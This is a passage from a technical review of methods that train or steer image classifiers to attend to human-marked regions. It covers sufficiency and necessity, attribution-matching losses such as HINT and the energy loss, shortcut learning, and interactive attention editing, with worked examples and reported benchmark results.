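Suppose the classifier starts with weights (4, 0.5) and someone asks it to attend to the object. Weights (6, −1.5) produce the same logits, 4.5 for every training image of class 1 and −4.5 for every one of class 0, so both pairs fit the labels equally well. The object's attribution has tripled in size and its share has risen from 11 to 20 per cent, so a loss that rewards size or share would reward this change. But the object is now evidence against its own class. Alone, it gives that class a probability of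 0.18, down from 0.62. The signed attribution would have revealed the problem, because it fell from 0.5 to −1.5.

With weights (6, 3), the object is sufficient and points in the right direction. It isn't necessary in any strong sense, since the classifier remains more than 99 per cent confident without it. Because the classifier is now so confident, the gradient of the probability with respect to the object is about fifteen times smaller than under the original weights. Ross and colleagues foresaw this problem. Someone who judged by that gradient would conclude that the classifier had started to neglect the object, even though it had learned to recognise class 1 from the object alone.

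These weights still fail if the patch flips. The patch then contributes −6, the object contributes 3, and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.05. Only the weights (0, 4.5) get this case right, because with them the patch has no effect. So a classifier can attend to the object, in the sense of sufficiency, and still use the patch.

A classifier can also stop relying on the patch without relying more on the object, if another feature predicts the label. If hurdles are a third feature that agrees with the label in training, weights of 0, 0.5 and 4 on patch, object and hurdles again give a logit of 4.5. The classifier is now invariant to the patch, but the object's share of the logit is still 11 per cent.

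Attending and ignoring are therefore separate requests, and a designer who wants both should normally ask for both. Ying and colleagues do this. One term in their objective rewards the right answer from the important regions alone:

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x_R),\ y\big)$$

A separate term penalises attribution on unimportant regions, a second rewards uncertainty when only unimportant regions are visible, and a third rewards agreement between the model's map and the person's marks.

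Some strict definitions combine the two requests. If covering the object must bring the probability back to 0.5, this classifier must give the patch zero weight, although that follows only because it adds its features. Kelly and Chockler also define a region as sufficient across several contexts, such as the region pasted over different images. If those contexts include a flipped patch, weights (6, 3) fail the test. But somebody has to supply the contexts, and a person who hasn't noticed the patch won't think to flip it.

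### Several regions that each suffice

Real images often contain more than one good reason for a label. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and searched for combinations that satisfied two conditions:

$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(x)$$

Here $N$ is a set of visible patches and $n$ is any smaller set within it. The region $N$ must keep at least 90 per cent of the confidence for the full image, and no $n$ may do so. In one photograph of a goldfinch, the VGG network confidently recognised the bird from each of three quite different regions. These included areas that two ordinary attribution maps might lead a viewer to dismiss.

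About 80 per cent of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. It is less clear how many images have several such regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image that share no patches, but they also report that 79 per cent of images have exactly one and 15 per cent have two, which would put the average much closer to one. Their search also uses an attribution map to choose which patches to try, so it could miss sufficient regions made up of patches that are dark on the map.

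A structured attention graph displays the results. Each sufficient region sits at the top, and below it are the smaller regions that remain after removing one patch at a time, each with the classifier's confidence. A viewer can see which patches can be removed with little effect and which cause a sharp drop in confidence. In a user study, 60 students saw two partly covered versions of an image and predicted which one the classifier would score higher. They averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 with the graph, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 with two kinds of attribution map. Guessing would give 5. People apparently learn very little from an ordinary attribution map about what would happen if part of the image were removed, which makes it much harder to decide whether the classifier neglects a region.

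If a person marks a dark region that is already sufficient, a request for sufficiency is harmless because the classifier meets it without changing. A request for a larger share would shift attribution between equally valid pieces of evidence. A request for strong necessity could do damage, because the classifier could meet it only by losing its ability to recognise the goldfinch from the other regions. It would then fail whenever a branch hid the marked region.

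Bharti and colleagues examined a network that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. They found that the sufficient region contained one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary region contained at least part of every one. A radiologist who marks a neglected haemorrhage may reasonably want the network to detect it from that region alone, which is sufficiency. Necessity makes sense here only for all the haemorrhages together, not for each one, because a patient with two haemorrhages still has one if the other is covered.

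### Evidence that consists in an absence

Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from zebras, and a person marks a horse's plain brown flank to point out that it has no stripes. The evidence is the absence of stripes, and an attribution map cannot highlight something that isn't in the photograph.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence, meaning that a unit in the network responds less when a certain pattern is present. They tested for it by pasting small image patches into the corners of photographs that strongly activated a unit. In a VGG-19 network, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen for their low activation lowered it to 0.94. The suppressing patterns often came from closely related classes, so a unit that responds to one breed of dog may also encode the absence of another breed's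 features.

Covering parts of the image doesn't help much with the zebra example. A grey rectangle over the flank has no stripes either, so the score for "horse" need not fall and the flank looks unnecessary. A completely grey image has no stripes, so the flank alone may do no better than nothing at all. What the person means requires an insertion:

$$f_{\text{horse}}(x \text{ with stripes in } R) < f_{\text{horse}}(x)$$

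Without being told that the message is about stripes, a program has no way to construct this test from the mask.

Rejection is also complicated because a network can use a feature's absence as evidence. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin lesions in which every benign image had a coloured patch and no malignant image did. They then penalised attribution to the patch in the usual way, using the attribution map for the image's own class. On test images without patches, average accuracy rose from 51 to 77 per cent. But when they put patches on the malignant images instead, the network recognised only 17 per cent of them. It seems to have stopped treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion while still treating its absence as a sign of a malignant one.

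They saw this when they computed the map for "malignant" on benign images, where the patch had a strong negative attribution. Penalising that attribution as well raised accuracy on malignant images with patches to 43 per cent. Average accuracy on images without patches reached 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained without the shortcut. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the network is largely free of the bias, which seems generous when it still misses more than half of the malignant lesions that have a patch. The penalty of Ross and colleagues sums over all the classes, so it is closer to this remedy than a penalty on one class.

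### Regions that matter only together

Under the corner rule in the coloured images of Ross and colleagues, the class depends on whether all four corners match, so one red corner is not enough to determine it. If a person marks a single neglected corner, it is reasonable to take the mark to mean that the corner is necessary, because the rule cannot be checked without it. The corner cannot be sufficient under this rule, and training the network to treat it as sufficient would encourage it to memorise which colours happened to appear there.

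Attribution maps work badly in such cases. Shrikumar and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, $\min(i_1, i_2)$, with both inputs at 0 in the reference. If $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 2$, the output is 2, and the simpler version of DeepLIFT assigns all of it to $i_2$. It assigns nothing to $i_1$, although setting $i_1$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. They developed another rule, RevealCancel, to address this. A person who trusted the simpler map would ask the classifier to attend to $i_1$, even though the output already depends on it.

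The same function shows why making a region necessary doesn't generally stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. Let $i_1$ be the patch and $i_2$ the object, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The object is now strictly necessary, because the output is 0 without it. But the patch is necessary too, so the classifier fails on any object that appears without one.

How often regions work jointly depends on the type of network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) removed patches one by one from the sufficient regions of 5,000 ImageNet images and counted the smaller regions that kept at least half of the original confidence, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, had 297 per image on average. Swin-T, a transformer, had 7,268, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design, had 5,360. Average region size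 doesn't explain why ConvNeXt-T had more than ResNet-50, because larger sufficient regions contain more smaller ones and ConvNeXt-T's were smaller on average.

Jiang and colleagues describe networks like ResNet-50 as more disjunctive, because they can reach high confidence from any of several small combinations of patches, and networks like Swin-T as more compositional, because they build up confidence from many parts at once. Much of the difference came from how the networks rescale their internal values during training (batch normalisation made them less compositional), and less from the choice between convolution and attention. Requiring a compositional network to give the right answer from one small region may conflict with how it normally combines evidence. The weaker requirement that the region raise the score would suit it better.

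### A shortcut that lies on the object

The square in Decoy MNIST and the source tag in the horse photographs both lie away from the object, so a person can mark the digit or the horse and leave the shortcut out. If the tag lay across the horse's flank, a mask of the whole horse would include it.

A classifier that uses only the tag can satisfy all six readings for that mask. The region has all the attribution, so it has the highest rank and the largest possible share. The classifier gives the right answer from the region alone, its confidence drops when the region is covered, and the region counts as evidence for "horse". Rejecting everything outside the mask changes nothing, because the classifier uses nothing there.

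If the tag has its own pixels, the person can leave it out of the request and reject it separately, though this takes much more careful marking. This doesn't work when the shortcut is a property of the object itself. If all the horses in the training data are brown and no other animal is, colour is a shortcut, but it occupies the same pixels as shape, so no mask can select one without the other. The person has to say which property of the region matters.

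## Training a classifier to use a marked region

To train a classifier to attend to a region, a designer has to turn one interpretation of that request into a quantity that training can raise or lower. Researchers have tried necessity, rank, share, sufficiency, and resemblance between the attribution map and the mask. Only some of these objectives also discourage the classifier from using the rest of the image. With any of them, a network can score well without using the region as the person intended.

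### A copy without the region must score lower

In *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition* (2011), Donahue and Grauman asked people who labelled images to draw polygons around whatever had most influenced their choice, such as the sink in a picture of a kitchen. They call the marked region a rationale. The training method came from Zaidan and colleagues, who had used it to predict whether film reviews were favourable.

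For each image $x_i$ with a rationale, a program makes a contrast example $v_i$, a copy that lacks the features inside the polygon. The classifier is a support vector machine with weights $w$, and the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_c\sum_i \gamma_i$$

subject to

$$y_i\,\langle w, x_i\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i, \qquad y_i\big(\langle w, x_i\rangle - \langle w, v_i\rangle\big) \ge \mu(1-\gamma_i)$$

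The left constraint is the usual requirement that each image fall clearly on the correct side of the decision boundary. The right constraint expresses the request to attend. It makes the region necessary by requiring that its removal lower the score for the image's own label by at least $\mu$. The nonnegative variables $\xi_i$ and $\gamma_i$ let the classifier violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty, and setting $C_c$ below $C$ makes that penalty smaller for rationales than for labels.

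Donahue and Grauman's program describes an image by many small patches, sorts the patches into 500 types and counts each type. It makes a contrast example by omitting the patches inside the polygon, which avoids the problem of the grey rectangle because no pixels are painted over. If the features are plain counts, the difference $x_i - v_i$ equals the patch counts inside the polygon, so the constraint requires those patches to support the label by themselves. For this linear classifier, necessity and direction are therefore the same requirement.

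The constraint doesn't stop the classifier from using anything outside the polygon. The counts also discard position, so a classifier can comply by giving weight to a type of patch common in the polygons, wherever it appears in the image. Someone who marks the sink gets a classifier that responds to sink-like patches, including those on a shop shelf.

A group of 545 online workers supplied 8,055 annotations for 15 types of scene. Training with these rationales raised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, from 0.120 to 0.140 for kitchens. Training only on the contents of the polygons the workers drew gave 0.128, so the rest of the image was useful too. Training with rationales beat every alternative in 13 of the 15 types, but in six types the result differed from ordinary training by 0.001 or less.

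In a second task, predicting whether users of a rating website had found a person attractive, the benefit depended on who drew the polygons. With 100 photographs of men per class, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 60.0 per cent with the researchers' rationales but stayed at 54.9 with those from online workers. Donahue and Grauman suspect that one annotator's tastes are more consistent and therefore easier to learn.

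Annotators could also name attributes, such as "smiling", instead of drawing. The contrast example then lowers the estimated strength of the named attributes and leaves the others unchanged. When annotators did this image by image, accuracy rose from 59.0 to 62.4 per cent for men, with no clear change for women.

### Ranking regions as people do

People can often tell that one region matters more than another without being able to give either a numerical score. HINT, which rewards right explanations, trains on these judgements. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) developed the method for networks that answer questions about pictures. These networks often guess from the wording of the question, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas, even when the bananas in the picture are unripe.

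The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people started with a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. It covers 40,554 pairs of pictures and questions, about 6 per cent of the dataset. The network works on boxes that an object detector has drawn, so HINT first converts each human map into one score per box. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average human attention inside box $r$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it,

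$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

An average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside gives a score of 0.75. The network's own score for the box is a sum of gradients,

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

where $o$ is the network's output for the correct answer and the $P^r_i$ are the numbers that describe box $r$. Selvaraju and colleagues use the correct answer even when the network prefers another, because they see no sensible way to define good evidence for a wrong answer. HINT can therefore learn from images that the network gets wrong, which Teso and Kersting's scheme leaves to the label alone.

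The two sets of scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of pairs in which people rank $r$ above $r'$ and the network does the opposite. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal{S}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for answering correctly. Suppose that people score three boxes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while the network's values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The network has wrongly placed the second and third boxes above the first, so the ranking part of the loss is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$.

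HINT has no separate penalty for relying on the rest of the image. But ranks are relative, so the important box can rise because the others fall. The loss also shrinks if all the gradients shrink. Dividing the three values by ten cuts it from 0.5 to 0.05, although the most important box is still ranked last. A network that ignored the picture would have zero gradients and a ranking loss of zero. The task loss is supposed to prevent this, but it can't on training questions that the network can answer from the wording alone.

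Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to questions about sport might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5 to 46.7 per cent on VQA-CP, and from 62.9 to 63.4 per cent on the standard version of the dataset. Using maps for a quarter of the available pairs was enough to raise accuracy on VQA-CP by about 5 points.

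The detailed results make it less clear that the network had learned to look at the right things. Nearly all the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45 to 67 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly on questions about numbers and rose by 3 points on the rest. An earlier method that used no human maps had already reached 65 per cent on yes/no questions. In a check on the standard dataset, the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones rose only from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Later experiments strengthen the doubt, because random regions helped as much as human ones.

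HINT clearly showed that the choice of map matters. Many networks for this task contain attention weights, which set how much of each box goes into the answer. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to these weights, accuracy on VQA-CP was 39.4 per cent, no better than before. Later layers could still discard what the weights passed on to them. The attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of masking each box, compared with 0.48 for the gradients. So a network can be trained to meet a request made through an unfaithful map and still give the same answers.

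### Matching the map to the mask

Schramowski and colleagues noticed in their own experiments that the gradient penalty and CAIPI's altered copies could correct a network that used a wrong feature, but not one that failed to use a right one. In a supplement to the sugar beet study, they replaced the penalty with a squared difference between mask and map:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_n\sum_d \big(A_{nd} - e_{nd}\big)^2$$

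Here $e_{nd}$ is the attribution of pixel $d$ in image $n$ for the true class, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The person's mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 for a relevant pixel, −1 for an irrelevant one and 0 where the person is indifferent.

This loss pushes attribution down outside the marked region more strongly than it pulls attribution up inside it. On a relevant pixel, the derivative pulls the attribution up with strength $2(1-e)$, which is never more than 2. On an irrelevant pixel, it pushes the attribution down with strength $2(1+e)$, which is never less than 2. A mask value of 0 still penalizes attribution, because the loss there grows as $e^2$, so it can't mark a pixel as neutral. This didn't affect the experiment, which used only 1 and −1.

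The experiment used photographs of elephants, giraffes, cats, dogs and trucks from the public COCO collection, with no planted shortcut. Outlines of the objects stood in for a person's marks, and the network was VGG-16 with Grad-CAM maps. The maps often highlighted only a small part of the animal before correction and covered more of it afterwards.

To check whether the new maps were informative, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in the images with an average colour and trained a fresh network on the result. Accuracy fell further with the corrected network's maps than with the original ones, so the corrected maps marked more informative pixels. This is only weak evidence of what the corrected network itself used, since a different network did the classifying.

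Their other test is more convincing. In the test images, they removed the pixels that scored highest on each network's own map, without retraining the networks. The corrected network lost more accuracy than the uncorrected one, whereas removing random pixels affected both about equally, so the corrected network did depend on the regions its map highlighted.

Training a classifier so that its attribution map fills an outlined region can still lower its accuracy. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with MEGL, which minimises the absolute difference between the map and the mask. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, training a vision transformer with MEGL raised the share of maps that hit the object from 87 to 91 per cent but reduced accuracy from 79.1 to 70.8 per cent. On the same images, MEGL raised the accuracy of ResNet-101,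 a convolutional network, from 70.3 to 72.7 per cent. The transformer's decline may not be due to training the map to fill the mask, because a method that only suppressed attribution outside the mask, using the same kind of map, reduced accuracy just as much, and a penalty on input gradients did not.

### Increasing the region's share

A person who draws a box around a horse includes some grass, and a loss that asks for every pixel in the box to be bright asks for the grass as well. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four losses to see which worked best with boxes of this kind. Let $M_p$ be 1 inside the boxes for a class and 0 elsewhere, $a_p$ the positive attribution of pixel $p$, and $\hat a_p$ the same value after scaling the map so that its maximum is 1. With $N$ pixels in the image and $|M|$ in the boxes,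 the losses are

$$\text{closeness:}\quad \frac1N\sum_p |M_p-\hat a_p| \qquad\qquad \text{coverage:}\quad -\frac1{|M|}\sum_p M_p\log \hat a_p$$

$$\text{outside penalty:}\quad \sum_p (1-M_p)\,\hat a_p^{\,2} \qquad\qquad \text{share:}\quad -\frac{\sum_p M_p a_p}{\sum_p a_p}$$

Closeness is similar to the loss in MEGL. The outside penalty generalises the 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues to any attribution map, and its full form also counts negative attributions. Rao and colleagues proposed the last loss, which they call the energy loss. Researchers had previously used it only to score attribution methods.

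An image with four cells shows how these losses differ. The box covers the object and a patch of background beside it. A shortcut and more background are outside the box. Each row of the table gives a possible map and its losses, where lower is better.

| Object, background in box, shortcut, rest | Closeness | Coverage | Outside penalty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0.725 | 2.30 | 1.01 | −0.15 |
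| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.225 | 1.15 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.225 | 1.15 | 0 | −1 |

Coverage only penalises a map for missing the marked area. It therefore gives a perfect score to the map in the second row, where the shortcut is as bright as before, and would give the same score to a completely uniform map. The outside penalty only penalises highlighting outside the box, so it hardly changes between the first two rows, although the box goes from dark to bright. Only the share loss improves clearly both when the box goes from dark to bright (first row to second) and when the shortcut goes dark (second row to third). It also doesn't require the classifier to use the background inside the box.

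None of the four can distinguish the last two rows, one with attribution on the object and the other with attribution on the background beside it. They also could not distinguish attribution on the object from attribution on a source tag inside the box. On real photographs, Rao and colleagues found that the energy loss tended to concentrate attribution on the object within the box more than closeness did, presumably because the object predicted the label better than the grass around it. A classifier with a strong shortcut inside the box might therefore behave differently.

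Rao and colleagues describe the energy loss in two ways: as raising attribution inside the box while lowering it outside, and as only telling the model which features not to use. The formula supports the former. If $I$ is the total positive attribution inside the box and $O$ the total outside, the derivatives of the share are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial I}\,\frac{I}{I+O} = \frac{O}{(I+O)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial O}\,\frac{I}{I+O} = -\frac{I}{(I+O)^2}$$

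When the box holds a tenth of the attribution, a small increase inside it improves the share nine times as much as an equal decrease outside. The loss therefore mainly encourages more attribution inside the box when the box holds little of it, and mainly discourages attribution outside once the box holds most of it.

The loss can't help when every attribution inside the box is negative, which may be when a request to attend is most needed. The share is then zero and small changes don't alter it, so the loss provides no gradient. The classifier has to start using the object for some other reason before the loss can have an effect. The loss also doesn't penalize negative attributions outside the box, so a network can still treat something in the background as evidence against a class.

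The experiments used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, many of which show several kinds of object. To save computation, each training step corrected the map for only one of the classes in an image. The energy loss gave the best balance between share and F1, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms. Closeness gave the best overlap between the boxes and the brightest parts of the map, which is nearly what that loss optimises. Some networks improved in both share and F1, in one case by 7.2 and 1.4 percentage points, but more often a larger share came with a somewhat lower F1. Rao and colleagues point out that background cues are just as helpful in these test images as in training, so a network that stops using them has a harder task.

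Boxes on only 25 training images from PASCAL VOC, 1 per cent of the total, raised the share by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.3. Boxes on 10 per cent of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them. These figures come from a B-cos network, which is designed so that its attribution map follows directly from its computation. Such networks responded better than ordinary ones when Rao and colleagues corrected maps at the level of pixels.

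The boxes could also be coarse. Enlarging them by up to 50 per cent barely affected the energy loss but harmed closeness, which trains the network to fill the whole box. An oversized box only shrinks the area that the energy loss suppresses. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiment with damaged masks, rejecting too little was also safer than rejecting too much.

Rao and colleagues also tested the losses on Waterbirds-100, where every land bird in the training photographs appears against land and every water bird against water. With boxes on 1 per cent of the images, accuracy on water birds on land rose from 43 to 56 per cent with the energy loss and to 51 per cent with the closeness loss. Both results are slightly better than guessing between the two classes, which would be right half the time.

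They then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the mask covered everything except the bird. Accuracy on the same group of images rose from 57 to 63 per cent with the energy loss. Since opposite masks helped with opposite tasks, the gain probably didn't come just from adding a penalty to the training. The result also shows that the loss doesn't inherently favour objects.

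### Training on the region alone

CAIPI makes copies of an image in which only the rejected part changes. To train a classifier to attend to a region, one can instead keep the marked region and change everything else. Chen and colleagues trained networks in two such ways, as controls for their own method. Random background removal replaces the area outside the mask with an average colour in some training images. Mixed-Rand cuts out the marked object and places it on a background from another photograph.

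Both then use the ordinary loss for predicting the label, without an attribution map. Random background removal, like the sufficiency term of Ying and colleagues, trains the classifier for sufficiency, which means getting the right answer from $x_R$ alone. The classifier can still use the rest of the image, because it can learn to rely on the object when it stands alone and on the background when there is one. Mixed-Rand also discourages use of the background, since a classifier that relies on it will often be wrong on the copies. In effect, Mixed-Rand applies CAIPI to everything outside the mask.

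Since neither method uses an attribution map, a network can't satisfy them by changing its map alone. But a tag on the horse's flank would appear with the horse in every copy, so a network could still rely on the tag. It could also learn to recognise the cut-out's outline, which is much sharper in a copy than in an ordinary photograph.

Across three networks and two datasets, random background removal averaged 67.6 per cent accuracy and Mixed-Rand 67.4, compared with 68.6 for the method of Chen and colleagues. One of these two simple controls was best in three of the six comparisons. A new explanation loss should have to beat both controls, because they use the same masks and are much easier to implement.

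### Raising and suppressing as separate terms

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use one loss term to raise attribution inside a mask and another to lower it elsewhere, so they could remove one and keep the other to test which matters. Their method adjusts trained networks, mainly vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them. Other models produce the masks, which cover parts and features typical of a class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. The masks can also include useful context, such as the water around a duck.

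The map $\Phi$ comes from AttnLRP, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the patches. With $S$ for the marked area and $\bar S$ for the rest, the two terms are

$$L_{\text{raise}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log \Phi_p, \qquad L_{\text{suppress}} = -\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

The values of $\Phi$ lie between 0 and 1. The first term is lowest when $\Phi$ is 1 throughout the marked area, and the second is lowest when $\Phi$ is 0 everywhere else. Elisha and colleagues give the second term more weight (1.2, against 0.5 for the first) because they regard reliance on the background as the main fault.

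A third term keeps the network's predictions stable by rewarding confidence in whatever label it currently predicts. According to Elisha and colleagues, without this term the maps come to resemble the outlines closely but accuracy drops severely, which shows that a network can satisfy an explanation loss while getting worse at its task. However, the term also reinforces the wrong label on any image the network misclassifies.

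Training used 1,500 photographs, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. Elisha and colleagues then tested the networks on collections chosen to be difficult. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that standard networks tend to get wrong, ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. This is the accuracy, in per cent, of one vision transformer (ViT-B) with and without each term:

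| Training | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| All terms | 82.6 | 24.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| Without raising | 81.3 | 24.1 | 42.1 | 34.4 |
| Without suppressing | 82.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 | 35.1 |
| Without stable predictions | 79.8 | 18.0 | 39.7 | 34.3 |

On ImageNet-A, removing the term that encourages attention to the marked region made no difference, while removing the term that suppresses the background lost more than half of the gain. On ImageNet-R, the attention term accounted for most of the gain. Elisha and colleagues note that the renditions in this dataset often have plain backgrounds, which leave less to suppress. On ObjectNet, either term alone produced nearly the full gain. The attention term therefore seems to add most where a misleading background isn't the problem, although this evidence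 comes from one network and the gain on ImageNet-R is only 2.5 points.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the raising term had less than half the weight of the other term. Removing the raising term also doesn't fully remove the pressure to increase attribution in the marked region. AttnLRP divides up a fixed total, the output score, so when training reduces attribution in the background, attribution in the marked region may rise even if no term directly rewards it.

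Marking typical parts worked slightly better than marking the whole object. In a separate run on ImageNet-A, the same network reached 26.1 per cent accuracy with masks of parts and 24.1 with complete outlines, up from 16.1, so the cruder outlines gave most of the benefit. Accuracy also improved on the 500 classes that had no training images. Averaged over four networks, it rose on ImageNet-A by 8.0 points for these classes and by 7.3 for the others, which suggests that the networks had not merely learned where to look for particular animals.

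The raising term has the same weakness as the coverage loss. It is lowest when all the marked patches are equally bright, whether or not they are equally informative. The water around a duck may deserve some attention, but probably not as much as the duck's bill, and a combined mask cannot represent the difference.

### Penalising only influential evidence

Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach in their own method and never ask for attribution inside the mask. They try to get the network to use the marked region by penalising only the outside areas that strongly support a prediction, so the network can still use ordinary context.

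They divide each image into 50 regions and search for a small set $S$ that scores highly on

$$F(S) = p(y \mid x_S) + \big(1 - p(y \mid x_{-S})\big)$$

The first part of the score measures sufficiency, which is the network's confidence in the correct label $y$ when only $S$ is visible. The second measures necessity and rises as covering $S$ lowers the network's confidence in $y$. The search repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most, and stops after ten regions or once the chosen regions alone give a confidence above 0.8.

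Training then applies two penalties. If the top region $v_1$ overlaps too little with the person's mask, the loss includes its score:

$$L_{\text{deviation}} = F(\{v_1\})$$

For each later region that lies outside the mask, the loss includes any improvement it brought. With $S_r$ for the first $r$ regions,

$$L_{\text{redundancy}} = \sum_{\substack{r\ge 2 \\ v_r \text{ outside}}} \max\big(0,\ F(S_r) - F(S_{r-1})\big)$$

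If the network relies most on the horse, the deviation penalty is zero, however the horse compares with the rest of the picture. Both penalties depend on the network's confidence on partly covered images, so changing only the gradients can't satisfy them. When Chen and colleagues trained three networks with the deviation penalty alone, two got most of the accuracy gain that the deviation and redundancy penalties produced together. The third, a vision transformer, got less than half of it.

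For CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, accuracy rose from 61.6 per cent with ordinary training on COCO photographs to 65.4 per cent. It rose from 53.8 to 58.1 per cent for a vision transformer and from 41.2 to 55.9 per cent for ResNet-101, though three older explanation losses also brought ResNet-101 above 55. On ImageNet-S, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 points. Maps from attribution methods not used in training also moved towards the objects in five cases out of six. Chen and colleagues warn that overlap between a map and an object doesn't prove that the network relies on the object.

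Chen and colleagues tried the same idea on a vision-language model that operates a phone by choosing where to tap, training it with boxes around the correct buttons. It tapped correctly in 89.2 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 84.6 per cent after ordinary training. The percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the difference three tasks. They call this a preliminary result from a single run.

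The objective doesn't direct the network to the marked region, so the network can also satisfy it by spreading its evidence over many outside regions that each contribute little or that the search never reaches. Both penalties apply only to images that the network labels correctly with a confidence above 0.75, so it can also avoid them by lowering its confidence. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to avoid constraining predictions that are already wrong. As a result, when a classifier mislabels an image because it overlooked the marked region, it learns nothing from that image's mask.

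## Redirecting attention on a single image

Training a classifier to attend to a region changes every prediction it makes afterwards. A person looking at one photograph of a horse may only want a new prediction for that photograph that takes the horse into account. The ordinary prediction for an image $x$ is $f(x)$, and the prediction when the person also supplies a mask $m$ is $f(x, m)$. A one-off request replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x, m)$ for this image and leaves the model unchanged, whereas training produces a new classifier $f'$ that should do better on later images without a mask.

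A one-off request only asks the model to give the region more weight when classifying this image. The person's reason may apply only to this image (perhaps a fence hides everything but the mane), and they can withdraw the request if the new answer looks worse. A lesson commits the classifier to a rule about other images, which the mask doesn't specify. In training, the mask also comes with a label, but someone making a one-off request usually doesn't know the right answer, so they can say where to look but can't check the result.

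A request affects only the current image if predictions on later images stay the same, whether or not the network's weights change. Judging by the weights alone would misclassify two systems described in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of how people correct programs that outline objects. BIFSeg adjusts its weights to a person's scribbles, but only to outline the object in the current image. MultiverSeg leaves its weights unchanged but keeps finished images and their outlines as examples for later ones.

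### Multiplying the features by a drawn map

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues let people redraw the attention map of a network that answers questions about photographs. The network divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and computes 2,048 numbers for each. An attention layer weights each cell based on the question, and the network uses the weighted numbers and the question to select one of 3,000 possible answers.

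In the interactive version, called active attention, a user first sees the map of weights and guesses whether the network will answer correctly. After seeing the answer, the user draws a new map, and the program multiplies it into the features:

$$v'_p = u_p\, v_p$$

Here $v_p$ is the set of numbers in cell $p$, and $u_p$ is the value the user drew there. The network then runs again on the question and the altered features and gives a second answer. Users tried to correct a wrong answer, or to get a different one if the first was right.

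Multiplication strengthens the highlighted cells relative to the rest, but it can't add information. If the numbers in a cell don't distinguish a horse from a donkey, changing $u_p$ won't help. Setting $u_p$ to zero doesn't completely remove a region either, because a convolutional network computes each cell partly from the surrounding pixels, so neighbouring cells may still contain information about the region.

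Ninety participants in six groups of 15 completed more than 10,000 trials, 1,021 of them with active attention. The people who redrew maps were more confident in their guesses about the network than the other groups that saw explanations, but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that one round of redrawing was too few, and that the drawn map acts only on the picture, not on how the network interprets the question. They report how well people predicted the network, but not how often a new map corrected a wrong answer.

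### Choosing which patches count

CHM-Corr, a classifier for 200 bird species, offers a more direct way to redirect a prediction because it compares parts of images. It finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the new one, divides the new photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, and compares these with corresponding patches in each candidate. The candidates with the most similar patches determine the predicted species.

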